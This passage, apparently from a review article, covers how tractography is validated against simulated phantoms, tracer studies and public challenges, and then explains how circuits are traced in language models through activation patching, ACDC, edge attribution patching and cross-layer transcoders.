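between axons: exp(−b [d⊥ + (d∥ − d⊥)(**g**·**n**)²])

in grey matter or fluid: exp(−b d)

In the model, water inside an axon moves only lengthwise, with diffusivity d. Between axons, water moves more easily along the fibres (d∥) than across them (d⊥). In grey matter and fluid, it moves equally in all directions. The challenge used b = 1,000 s/mm², with d and d∥ both 1.2 × 10⁻³ mm²/s in white matter and d⊥ a quarter of that. When the gradient points along the fibres, water inside and between axons keeps 30% of its signal. When the gradient points across them, water inside axons keeps all of its signal and water between axons keeps 74%. Tractography estimates the fibre direction from this difference.

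The simulation sums the weighted signals within each voxel. The team then added noise, distortion, ghost images and small head movements. They chose 2 mm voxels and 32 gradient directions to match a clinical scan of five to ten minutes.

### Twenty-one real bundles and 88 false ones

The 96 submissions to the challenge each contained, on average, 21 of the 25 real bundles and 88 false ones. None contained all 25. The 69 submissions that contained at least 23 real bundles each had at least 37 false ones. Those among the 69 that also recovered more than half of the real bundles' volume had between 99 and 204 false bundles.

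The individual streamlines were somewhat more accurate. On average, 54% belonged to a real bundle, 36% joined regions that have no connection in the simulated brain, and 10% joined nothing. The hardest bundles to find were the anterior and posterior commissures, two small links between the halves of the brain that are at most two voxels wide.

Some groups cleaned up their results before submitting them. One used clustering software to keep only the larger clusters of streamlines, and 92% of the streamlines it kept were valid. Others edited their reconstructions by hand to match known anatomy. Maier-Hein and colleagues estimated that this editing reduced the volume wrongly added to bundles by 16 percentage points, but also reduced the correctly recovered volume by 15 points and removed about four real bundles.

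### The same errors with perfect fibre directions

These errors might have come from the simulated scan, which was noisy and fairly coarse. Maier-Hein and colleagues tested this by skipping the scan and giving the true fibre directions to two independently written deterministic trackers. They repeated the test at seven voxel sizes from 2 mm to 0.5 mm.

| Average result | Challenge submissions | Trackers given the true directions |
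|---|---|---|
| Volume of real bundles recovered (overlap) | 36% | 76% |
| Volume wrongly added (overreach) | 29% | 29% |
| Streamlines in real bundles | 54% | 71–82% |
| False bundles | 88 | 102 |

When given the true directions, the trackers recovered twice as much of the real bundles without adding more false volume around them. They still produced 102 false bundles on average, and never fewer than 73. Better images could therefore make tractography much more complete but would not by themselves remove the false bundles.

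Strictly, the test applies to methods that build paths from local directions alone. A method with other information, such as known anatomy or tissue differences between bundles, might do better. The team tried some anatomical constraints and some methods that fit all paths together, but none detected bundles better than the challenge submissions did.

The explanation is a geometric problem called a bottleneck. Suppose one bundle runs from A to A′ and another from B to B′, and the two run side by side in the same direction for a few centimetres in the middle. Each voxel in the shared stretch has a single fibre direction, and that direction is correct. But when a streamline from A reaches the far end of the stretch, the local directions don't show whether it should continue to A′ or B′. The pairings A–A′, A–B′, B–A′ and B–B′ all follow the measured directions equally well, but only A–A′ and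 B–B′ are real.

The number of false pairings grows quickly with the number of bundles. If k bundles share a bottleneck, there are k² ways to match an entrance with an exit, and only k of them are real. Seven bundles allow 49 pairings, of which 42 are false. Smaller voxels help if each bundle keeps to its own part of the bottleneck, because a streamline's position then indicates which bundle it is in, but they help much less if the bundles mix.

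Maier-Hein and colleagues found such a bottleneck in the temporal lobe, both in the simulated brain and in real Human Connectome Project data. Dozens of coherent bundles ran through it in the reconstructions, although the signal there often showed only one direction. The bundles contained similar numbers of streamlines, so discarding the thinnest would not have separated the real from the false. Schilling and colleagues found that most fibre orientations in real white matter carry more than one bundle, which suggests that bottlenecks are common there.

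This also explains why so many groups made the same mistakes. Their software differed, but it was working with the same ambiguous directions.

### How 93% specificity gives 23% precision

The challenge's low precision and high specificity both follow from these counts. The 25 real bundles have 50 end regions, and the organisers counted every pairing of these regions, including each region with itself, which gives the 1,275 candidates (50 × 51/2). The average submission reported 88 of the 1,250 absent bundles, a false-positive rate of only 7%. But it found 21 real bundles, so the false ones outnumbered the real ones by about four to one.

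In general, if p is the share of candidate connections that are real, then

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With p = 25/1,275 (about 0.02), a recall of 85% and a specificity of 93%, this gives a precision of about 20%. The published figure is 23% because the organisers calculated precision for each submission and then averaged the results, which can differ from the precision of an average submission. A method that found 21 real bundles would need a specificity of 98.3% for even half of its bundles to be real.

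Precision depends on how common real connections are. In a phantom where 22% of the candidate pairs are connected, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 77%, so precision scores from different phantoms can't be compared directly.

Another weakness of specificity is that it depends on how many unlikely pairings the organisers include. If they had dropped half of the absent pairings as anatomically absurd, but none of the 88, specificity would have fallen to 86% with the same reconstructions, while precision would have stayed the same.

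### A phantom made with the method it tests

The challenge tested tractography on a simulated brain whose bundles came from tractography. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn that this phantom may favour algorithms similar to the one that helped to create it, which matters when using it to rank methods. They think the effect on their main finding is very limited, because the false bundles come from the ambiguity of local directions and still appear when the tracker has the true directions. They expect a more complex phantom to produce even more false bundles.

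Phantoms made without tractography support these findings. The FiberCup's makers chose its seven bundles by hand, and the tracking with the best coverage still joined most of the wrong pairs of ends. False bundles also far outnumbered real ones in the simulated data set that Schiavi and colleagues used. That data set came from a different challenge in 2013, and its designers drew up the bundles to imitate the brain's bends, crossings and branches.

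It is still unclear how closely the simulated brain's geometry matches that of a real brain. If the original tractography merged bundles that are separate in the volunteer, or missed a difficult branch, the simulated brain has too many bottlenecks or too few, which changes the count of false bundles. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn that users of tractography should not expect the same ratio of real to false bundles in their own data.

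A bundle that is false in the simulated brain may exist in people. For example, the organisers left out the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, which they planned to add to a later version. Many submissions contained a bundle resembling it, which was an error in the simulated brain but is not evidence that people lack the tract.

The scoring was also imperfect. In *Validate your white matter tractography algorithms*, Renauld, Théberge and colleagues (2023) re-examined all 96 submissions and found that the reference bundles themselves contained broken and looping streamlines. When they scored the reference against itself with the original software, its Dice score was only 92%. The software had also assigned many streamlines to the wrong bundle. After they corrected this, the number of submissions credited with the posterior commissure rose from 2 to 25.

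Renauld and colleagues confirmed the general conclusions of the challenge but stopped using the number of false bundles as a score. That number depends on how software groups stray streamlines, and a few misplaced ones can raise it quickly. The figure of 88 false bundles and the precision of 23% are therefore rough. The comparison with the true fibre directions is less affected, since both counts came from the same study. The share of valid streamlines hardly changed, at 52.5% under the new scoring.

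They also list anatomical mistakes in the phantom. For example, part of one bundle to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, loops back into the cerebellum's cortex along a path that does not exist in people. They advise users not to treat the bundles as an anatomical reference.

### Two monkeys and a simpler phantom

The 2018 3D-VoTEM challenge used both tracer data and a physical phantom. *Limits to anatomical accuracy of diffusion tractography using modern approaches* (Schilling, Nath and colleagues, 2019) reports 176 submissions from nine groups, divided fairly evenly among three data sets. The first was the very detailed macaque scan from the study by Thomas and colleagues, with two tracer pathways mapped in other animals. The second was a squirrel monkey scan, with a tracer pathway from the same brain. The third was a commercial phantom with 16 bundles between 2 and 6 mm thick, which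 the organisers scanned on two machines.

For the monkeys, the organisers checked which regions each submission connected to the starting region and scored the result with Youden's J. Where they knew the true path voxel by voxel, they used the Dice coefficient.

| Data set | Score | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque, pathway from motor cortex | Youden's J | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Macaque, pathway from visual cortex | Youden's J | 0.30 | 0.58 |
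| Squirrel monkey, pathway from motor cortex | Youden's J | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Squirrel monkey, same pathway | Dice | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Phantom, first scanner | Dice | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Phantom, second scanner | Dice | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The submissions did better on the phantom than on the squirrel monkey, which Schilling and colleagues attribute to the phantom's sparse, well-separated bundles. Even on the phantom, some submissions that recovered the full bundles added false volume equal to 1.5 to 5 times the real volume. In the squirrel monkey, submissions that kept false volume below 10% often recovered less than a quarter of the pathway.

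The macaque scan was sharper and less noisy than the squirrel monkey scan, but its scores were lower. Schilling and colleagues take this as a sign that a pathway's complexity matters as well as image quality. But the macaque tracer data came from animals other than the one scanned, which would also lower the scores somewhat.

Most macaque submissions had high specificity but missed many real connections, the opposite of the pattern in the simulated brain. Thresholds partly explain this difference. No submission in any of the three data sets found nearly all the real connections with almost no false ones.

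For sixty-seven submissions, teams filtered or edited the streamlines after tracking, based on anatomy or the fit to the scan. Many of these submissions had fewer false positives, but Schilling and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them and the rest. The two sets of submissions also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is a weak test of filtering. Scoring the same reconstruction before and after filtering would be a better test.

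### Have the scores improved?

Scores on a newer phantom are much higher, but that phantom is also easier. The Diffusion-Simulated Connectivity (DiSCo) challenge of 2021 used three simulated one-cubic-millimetre blocks of tissue, each crossed by about 12,000 tubes. Its organisers calculated the scan by following simulated water particles, one per cubic micrometre, as they moved inside and around the tubes. This takes far more computing than the formulas of the 2015 challenge but gives a more realistic signal.

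Each block had 16 regions, which make 120 possible pairs. In the block used for the final test, 26 of those pairs were connected. Contestants estimated how strongly each pair was connected. Girard, Rafael-Patiño and colleagues (2023), in *Tractography passes the test*, report that 14 teams submitted 111 tables of connections. On average, each team's best table had a correlation of 0.95 with the true strengths, compared with about 0.6 in the monkey studies. The average area under the ROC curve was also 0.95. One team classified 116 of the 120 pairs correctly and reported no false connections.

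There are several reasons to discount these scores. The teams had a training block with its full ground truth, and the two that reported no false connections used it to choose their thresholds. Nobody has such a training set for a human brain. The scan had noise, but no distortion or movement. A voxel contained at most 82 tubes, far fewer than the axons in a voxel of a real brain scan. Girard and colleagues conclude from the high scores that the phantom oversimplifies the brain. They recommend using it to compare methods, but do not expect its results to transfer directly to real data.

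Two false connections appeared in 73% and 71% of the 111 tables. Both joined neighbouring regions, probably because streamlines switched from one real bundle to another where the bundles met at a shallow angle or shared a bottleneck. All the tables missed one real connection, and at least 95% missed two others. These three were among the weakest in the phantom and ran through its crowded centre. The organisers' threshold also contributed to these misses, because the weakest real connections were only slightly above it.

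Testing newer methods on an old scan is a fairer measure of progress. Schilling and colleagues did this in 3D-VoTEM, using a macaque scan on which Thomas and colleagues had tested earlier methods almost five years before. The best Youden's J had risen by just 0.05.

On the ISMRM phantom, Renauld and colleagues reached a Dice score of 64% with an up-to-date processing pipeline, compared with 58% for the best original submission under the same rules. Their tracking algorithm already existed in 2015, although no team had chosen it. Much of the gain seems to have come from preparing the data better. Without one correction for image distortion, the score fell to 57%. They had also adjusted the white-matter mask, which determines where tracking may start, to resemble the true bundles, an adjustment the original contestants could not have made. A second version of the pipeline recovered a record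 91% of the real bundles' volume, but it added so much false volume that its Dice score was only 57%.

Researchers still use the ISMRM phantom to test neural networks that learn to track. *DDTracking* (2025) reports more valid streamlines, fewer invalid ones and higher overlap than any of the methods it was compared with. Its training data and the scan that supplied the phantom's bundles both came from the Human Connectome Project, so the test is not fully independent of the training. An abstract on combining existing algorithms, in the *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography*, reports that one hybrid had the best correlation on a DiSCo phantom, and the most valid connections and the highest overlap on the ISMRM phantom. The researchers had made the DiSCo scan noisier and reduced it to 30 directions, which is closer to clinical conditions.

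These results suggest that tracking is improving, but they are hard to compare with the scores from 2015. *A foundation for systematic analysis of transformers and RNNs for tractography* (2026), which compares two types of neural network, acknowledges that its models used information the original contestants did not have, which may have artificially raised their scores. It also notes that one extra step can carry a streamline into the wrong region of grey matter and create a false connection, so a small difference in the stopping rule can change the score. To address these problems, it proposes a new phantom, with every setting outside the neural network fixed in advance.

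Descoteaux and colleagues want a more ambitious "virtual brain" that combines microscopy, dissection and diffusion scans. They would like a collection of these from different brains, covering the cortex, brainstem and deep grey matter, so that researchers could also see how much real anatomy varies between people.

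## Does knowing some of the anatomy make the other tracts more accurate?

Tractography can be very accurate when researchers already know a pathway's route, because they can delete the streamlines that leave it. Knowing one pathway's route helps much less with tracing the others. Settings that work well for one injection site are often less accurate for another, although careful image processing reduces the difference.

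### Tuning at one site and testing at another

*Insights from the IronTract challenge* (Maffei, Girard and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that tested this directly. The organisers had tracer data and a 48-hour scan from each of two macaques. One, which Grisot and colleagues had studied, had dye in the frontal pole. The other had a different dye in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. The organisers scored the streamlines voxel by voxel.

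The teams tuned their methods on the frontal-pole case. They were given the scan and the location of the injection, uploaded their streamline maps and received a score. They could adjust their settings and resubmit as often as they liked. They then ran the tuned method on the other animal, without feedback, and the organisers ranked them on that result.

The two injection sites send axons through many of the same bundles, but by different routes. Most axons from the frontal pole run straight back into the internal and external capsules. Axons from the other site first head towards the midline and then follow a more winding course.

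Each team submitted maps at many thresholds, which let the organisers draw a ROC curve. The score was the area under the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is at most 0.3:

partial AUC = ∫ sensitivity d(false-positive rate), from 0 to 0.3

A perfect method scores 0.3, and random guessing scores 0.3²/2 = 0.045. The score covers a range of thresholds, so a team gained no advantage from choosing a strict or lenient default.

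Twelve teams finished the first round, and the organisers ranked 16 submissions. The mean score fell from 0.20 at the tuning site to 0.16 at the test site. Maffei and colleagues put the average drop at 25%, slightly more than these rounded means imply. Three teams scored about the same at both sites, and two of them scored above 0.23 at the test site, where no other team exceeded 0.18. Several teams had roughly matched the eventual winner at the tuning site, so a good score there did not show which methods would do well at another site.

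### What changed when everyone used the same processing

The two successful teams had used different tracking methods and had also prepared and filtered their data differently from the rest. In the second round, the organisers asked every team to use the winner's image clean-up, which removed noise and corrected for motion and distortion. The teams kept their own methods for estimating fibre directions and tracking them.

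The organisers also supplied two ways to post-process the streamline maps. The winning team's method applied a Gaussian filter, which blurs the map slightly so that it also covers neighbouring voxels. The method from the runner-up in consistency also blurred the map, but first kept only streamlines that passed through at least one of five large structures known to carry prefrontal axons, such as the external capsule and the corpus callosum.

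Most of the returning teams improved, by 2–30% at the tuning site and 2–85% at the test site, and the gap between the sites shrank. Surprisingly, blurring alone worked almost as well as blurring plus anatomy. The winner stayed ahead, with a sensitivity of 0.96 at a false-positive rate of 0.1 on the full scan, so its tracking method probably mattered too.

It isn't clear which step helped most, because the second round changed the clean-up and the finishing steps together, and Maffei and colleagues did not measure their effects separately. In the first round, only about half of the teams removed noise, and only four corrected for the distortions caused by eddy currents in the scanner.

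The second round is also a weaker test of generalisation than the first. The organisers chose these processing steps because two teams had done well at both sites, so the results at the test site had already influenced the choice. A third injection would show whether the improvement carries over to a new site, preferably one outside the prefrontal cortex, since both of these sites are within it.

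More teams found the branch that leads to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, but every team still had trouble with the sharp turn into the temporal part of the uncinate fasciculus. The winning method's estimates of fibre direction were broader than most, which Maffei and colleagues think helps probabilistic tracking where fibres branch or fan out.

### Tuning on ten brains

A team that tunes on only one site can easily fit its settings to that site's peculiarities. In *Optimization and validation of diffusion MRI-based fiber tracking with neural tracer data* (2020), Gutierrez, Skibbe and colleagues tuned on ten marmosets (small monkeys) and tested on six others. Each animal had an injection at a different point in the left prefrontal cortex.

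In the first experiment, an optimisation program adjusted three settings of a common probabilistic tracker to help the tracker find more real connections without adding many false ones. The settings were the sharpest bend the tracker allows, the signal level at which it stops, and the shortest streamline it keeps. The researchers then averaged the best settings from the ten brains.

With the averaged settings, sensitivity rose from 0.30 to 0.46 in the tuning brains and from 0.32 to 0.47 in the test brains. The false-positive rate also rose, from 0.023 to 0.065 and from 0.03 to 0.07 respectively. The similar changes in both groups are only limited evidence that the settings generalise, because the test was not fully independent. The scores compare each brain's streamlines with pooled tracer results from 20 animals, including the six test animals, so the program had used the test animals' tracer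 results during tuning, though not their scans.

A separate score, which compared each brain only with its own injection, is a fairer test. Sensitivity on this measure also improved in the test brains, but the results differed between the two groups of animals. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that individual variation may explain the difference.

In a second experiment, they tuned a method that fits all the streamlines to the scan together. Tuning raised its coverage of the tracer-labelled axons from 0.9% to 15%, but the method still missed most of them. The coverage measure gives more weight to distant and brightly labelled voxels.

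### What happens when researchers know the whole route

Schilling, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Brain connections derived from diffusion MRI tractography can be highly anatomically accurate*, tested how accurate tractography can be when someone knows the pathway in detail. They used the same macaque scan and two tracer pathways as Thomas and colleagues and the 3D-VoTEM challenge. One pathway starts in the motor cortex and the other in the visual cortex.

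They generated five million streamlines throughout the brain, then used the tracer atlas's drawings and written descriptions to edit them. They drew inclusion regions, which a streamline must pass through, and exclusion regions, which it must not touch. To isolate the motor fibres that cross to the other half of the brain, for example, they drew one inclusion region in the middle of the corpus callosum and three exclusion regions. The exclusion regions removed streamlines that crossed elsewhere, strayed into a neighbouring bundle, or headed outwards before turning in.

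They separated the motor pathway into 15 groups of streamlines and the visual pathway into 10, checking the score and adjusting the regions as they went. This took about 50 hours. They also tried using regions from a standard macaque atlas, which they could not reshape to fit this brain.

| Pathway and type of region | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Best earlier J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
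| Motor, drawn by hand | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Motor, ready-made | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Visual, drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Visual, ready-made | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Before the manual editing, the probabilistic streamlines had a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of only 0.27. The editing therefore removed nearly all of the false territory and little of the real pathway. (Manual editing in the 2015 simulated-brain challenge had removed real bundles along with false ones, but those editors did not know the correct anatomy.) In these two cases, the software had already produced the streamlines needed to cover the real pathway, and the difficulty was picking them out from among millions.

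The scores apply to fairly large regions of the brain. Schilling and colleagues note that stray streamlines remained inside those regions, so a voxel-by-voxel comparison might have given worse scores. Both pathways are also large and well defined, so small or winding ones would probably be harder to isolate even with good descriptions.

### Is this circular?

The test is partly circular, because the atlas that supplied the rules also supplied the correct answers, and the researchers adjusted their regions while watching the score. Schilling and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as an upper bound on what tractography can achieve. They did avoid the most direct circularity in the hand-drawn version by not using the scoring regions themselves as inclusion or exclusion regions.

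Suppose, as an extreme case, that a rule correctly requires every streamline from region A to end in region A′. The result will contain no false connections from A, whatever the scan looks like, so its perfect precision won't show that the software could have distinguished A′ from any other destination. Someone with a wrong description of the anatomy could probably also have found a convincing bundle to match it, because the unedited streamlines reached 73% of the regions where the tracer was absent.

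This matters less to a surgeon who already knows that a tract exists and uses the scan to find where it runs in a particular patient. It matters a great deal to someone looking for new pathways, who has no description from which to draw the regions. Schilling and colleagues expect tractography to have limited accuracy for such exploration and advise checking the results with tracers or dissection. Maier-Hein and colleagues similarly call limited knowledge of the anatomy the real challenge.

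Researchers can best answer the circularity objection by writing their rules from some injections and then scoring them, unchanged, at an injection they didn't use, where the rules could fail. This only works for rules that apply to more than one pathway, such as "streamlines may cross between the hemispheres only through the known bridges." Gutierrez and colleagues included a similar rule when tuning their second method. A rule that streamlines from one particular site must end in the putamen can't be tested this way, because it makes no prediction about any other site.

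IronTract came close to such a test. The five structures in its anatomical filter came from general knowledge of prefrontal connections, based on earlier tracer experiments. The filter helped at the test site, but only slightly more than blurring did. This is modest evidence that general anatomical knowledge carries over between neighbouring sites, and little evidence about the rest of the brain.

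Recent studies have used tracer findings to guide their tracking, but not all of them provide a test of this kind. *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus* used traced neurons to adjust the starting, inclusion and exclusion regions for one tract in the macaque. It also limited that tract's bends to 20°, compared with 45° for the other tracts. These changes may well give a better map of the tract, but the map's agreement with the same tracing data would not be independent support. In *Cross-species Standardised Cortico-Subcortical Tractography*, Assimopoulos, Warrington and colleagues (2025) designed tracking rules from macaque tracer studies and applied them to humans. Researchers can check the macaque results against tracers, but they have no tracer data for checking the human results.

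### Learning from tracers and microscopy

Researchers can train a neural network on the anatomical data instead of writing rules. In *Using mesoscopic tract-tracing data to guide the estimation of fiber orientation distributions*, Liang, Arefin and colleagues used tracer data from the Allen Mouse Brain Connectivity Atlas to train a network that estimates fibre directions from diffusion scans of mice. Tractography based on its estimates was more specific than a conventional method and similarly sensitive. But mouse brains have relatively little white matter and far fewer voxels with several fibre directions than human brains, so a network trained on mice may not work well on human scans.

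*Microscopy-informed structural connectivity mapping in the in vivo human brain* uses a macaque instead. Its network learned fibre directions from polarized-light images of thin brain slices, and the researchers compared the resulting pathways with tracer data. This avoids much of the circularity because the network was not trained on the tracer connections used to score it.

The network did no better than the conventional method on the main tracer scores. The areas under their ROC curves were almost equal, and the network's connection strengths correlated with the tracer data at 0.585, compared with 0.618 for the conventional method. The microscopy-based directions that the network had learned to imitate scored only 0.621, so even a perfect imitation would have made little difference to this correlation.

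The network did have an advantage in the internal capsule, a bottleneck where fibres from the trunk, arm and face areas of the motor cortex run close together. It kept the three groups in their known order in both macaque and human scans, while the conventional method mixed them. This is encouraging, but it is a small test of one well-known structure, and the researchers had already seen the same order in the microscopy-based data used for training.

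Testing these methods at many more held-out sites would help settle how far they generalise. Outlining labelled axons by hand on many slices is the main obstacle. *Fully Automated Segmentation of Fiber Bundles in Anatomic Tracing Data* (2025) presents software that outlines them automatically, which its developers tested on several macaque brains with injections in different places. *Tractography-Driven Synthetic Data Generation for Fiber Bundle Segmentation in Tracer Histology* (2026) adds artificial images to the training data because hand-labelled examples are scarce. An earlier program for macaque slices needed improvised filtering to remove false positives, so anatomists will still have to check some automatic outlines before using them as ground truth.

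## How is a circuit traced in a language model, and what does the trace leave out?

Researchers trace circuits in two main ways. They can test the connections between parts of the original network and keep the ones that matter for a task, or they can build a more readable substitute and trace one output back through it. The first approach produces a map of large components whose individual functions still need explaining. The second produces steps that a person can often put into words, but it does not show why the network moved information from one word to another, which features stayed inactive because they were suppressed, or what happened in activity the substitute fails to reproduce.

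### Testing one connection at a time

The first approach treats a transformer as a graph. The nodes are the MLPs and the attention heads, the units in an attention layer that each separately determine which tokens to take information from. Every node adds its output to the list of numbers at each token position, known as the residual stream. Later nodes read from that list, so each node has edges to all the nodes after it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model often used for such work, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports roughly 32,000 edges between them.

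Activation patching tests whether an edge affects the model's output on a task. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "John". They then run a corrupted prompt, in which a swapped name changes the right answer, and store the activations. Finally, they run the clean prompt again, but replace the value one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run. If the output changes, the edge was carrying information needed for the task.

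Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the full graph and work backwards from the output.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn and patch each one with its corrupted value.
3. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
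4. If the patch raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

The edges that remain are the circuit. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The result depends on τ, much as a tractography result depends on the minimum number of streamlines. It also depends heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one experiment the order in which ACDC tried the edges affected it too.

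ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests, which is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the test with an estimate, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP):

estimated effect = (e_corrupt − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

Here e is the vector that the edge carries, and L is a measure of success on the task, such as the gap between the model's logits (raw scores for possible next tokens) for "John" and "Mary". The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the change in L for a small change in e. Two forward runs and one backward run of the model give the estimates for all edges, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

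The formula assumes that L changes linearly as e moves from its clean value to its corrupted one, which is often wrong. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were typically about twice the size of the real patching effects and explained only 27% of their variance. EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This test is limited because the hand-found circuits are themselves imperfect.

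Most newer methods try to correct the straight-line estimate. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a common failure in which a near-zero gradient at the clean prompt makes the estimate too small, even for an edge that matters. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also uses how the gradient changes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether the errors found by patching a few components can be used to correct the estimates for the rest.

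Better estimates for single components do not guarantee a better circuit, as that last paper points out. If either of two heads can do the same job alone, patching one changes almost nothing. Both may therefore look unimportant, even though the task fails when both are removed.

Some methods avoid gradient estimates or corrupted prompts. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) bring together 13 algorithms in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* and recommend EAP-IG as the default. Two of the 13 need only clean prompts. One learns which components it can switch off without harming performance, and the other splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part through the network. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train one program to prune circuits for 12 behaviours. The program then found circuits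 for seven other behaviours without further training, although a fresh search for each behaviour gives smaller circuits with less computation.

### Behavioural faithfulness

After finding a circuit, researchers usually check whether it can do the task alone. They leave the circuit's edges at their clean values, give every other edge its corrupted value, and see how much of the original behaviour remains. Behavioural faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full network's output. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) calculates it as

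F = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupt) / (Y_clean − Y_corrupt)

where Y is the score on the task. Suppose the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 4 in the clean run and falls short of it by 2 in the corrupted run. If the gap is 3.1 with only the circuit intact, then F = (3.1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.85. A score of 1 means that the circuit recovers the full effect, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run.

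Khadka uses a version that compares all the next-token probabilities instead of one gap:

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut

KL is the divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, and KL_cut is the same divergence when every edge is cut. The two formulas can disagree because a circuit could preserve the gap between "John" and "Mary" while changing the probabilities of other words.

The score also depends on whether the rest of the network is replaced with values from a corrupted prompt, average values or zeros. Seth and colleagues warn that switching between these options can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers report how they calculated it.

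A circuit can match the model's output without following the same internal steps, so even a perfect score does not establish mechanistic faithfulness. Finding an important head through patching also does not explain what the head does. Heads and MLPs each play many unrelated roles, so researchers who want a readable account need smaller units.

### A readable substitute for the MLPs

The second approach gets those smaller units from a transcoder, a substitute trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has many more units, called features, than the residual stream has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time. This makes features easier to interpret than neurons. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

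Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small 18-layer research model. If **x**^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations at that layer are

**a**^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ **x**^ℓ)

The encoder matrix W_enc^ℓ has one row for each feature. The product of that row and **x**^ℓ shows how strongly the input matches what the feature responds to. JumpReLU keeps the value if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP's output **y**^ℓ as

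**ŷ**^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) **a**^ℓ′, summed over ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

Each decoder matrix W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) holds the vectors that the features of layer ℓ′ write to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between **ŷ**^ℓ and **y**^ℓ in every layer and penalizes having many active features.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, averaged 88 active features per token, and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, averaged 235 active features per token, and had an error of 21.7%.

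A replacement model uses the CLT in place of the MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest CLT chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts by using only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Small errors accumulate because each layer of the replacement model works from the imperfect output of earlier layers.

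### Making the substitute match on one prompt

A substitute that gives the wrong token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original model's output, so Ameisen and colleagues make a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the CLT's reconstruction of it, and add these differences back as fixed error terms, one for each layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each head takes from each token) and the factors by which the model rescales its activations.

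The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Researchers still have to test the traced steps by changing features in the original model.

Freezing makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so it is easy to calculate. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge weight is

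A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_(s→t) is the total linear weight of all the paths between them. Along the residual stream alone, w_(s→t) is the dot product of the vectors that s writes before t's layer with the encoder vector of t.

To work one case with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and rescaling changes nothing. A "Dallas" feature in layer 1 has an activation of 4. It writes along (0.5, 0.1) in layer 1 and (0.3, 0.2) in layer 2. A "Texas" feature at the same token in layer 3 has the encoder vector (1, −0.5). Then

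w = (0.8, 0.3) · (1, −0.5) = 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65

A = 4 × 0.65 = 2.6

If the "Texas" feature were at a later token instead, an attention head would have to carry the information there. If the head gave the "Dallas" position an attention weight of 0.5 and copied the vector unchanged, the edge weight would be half as large, at 1.3. The calculation uses the 0.5 but does not explain why the head attended to "Dallas" that strongly.

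Suppose the "Texas" feature at the same token also receives 0.6 from the token itself, −0.8 from another feature and 1.0 from an error term. Its total input is 2.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.4. If this exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature is active with a value of 3.4.

An attribution graph contains these edges for the whole prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, which in turn lead to features that promote "DAG".

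### How much of the computation the features cover

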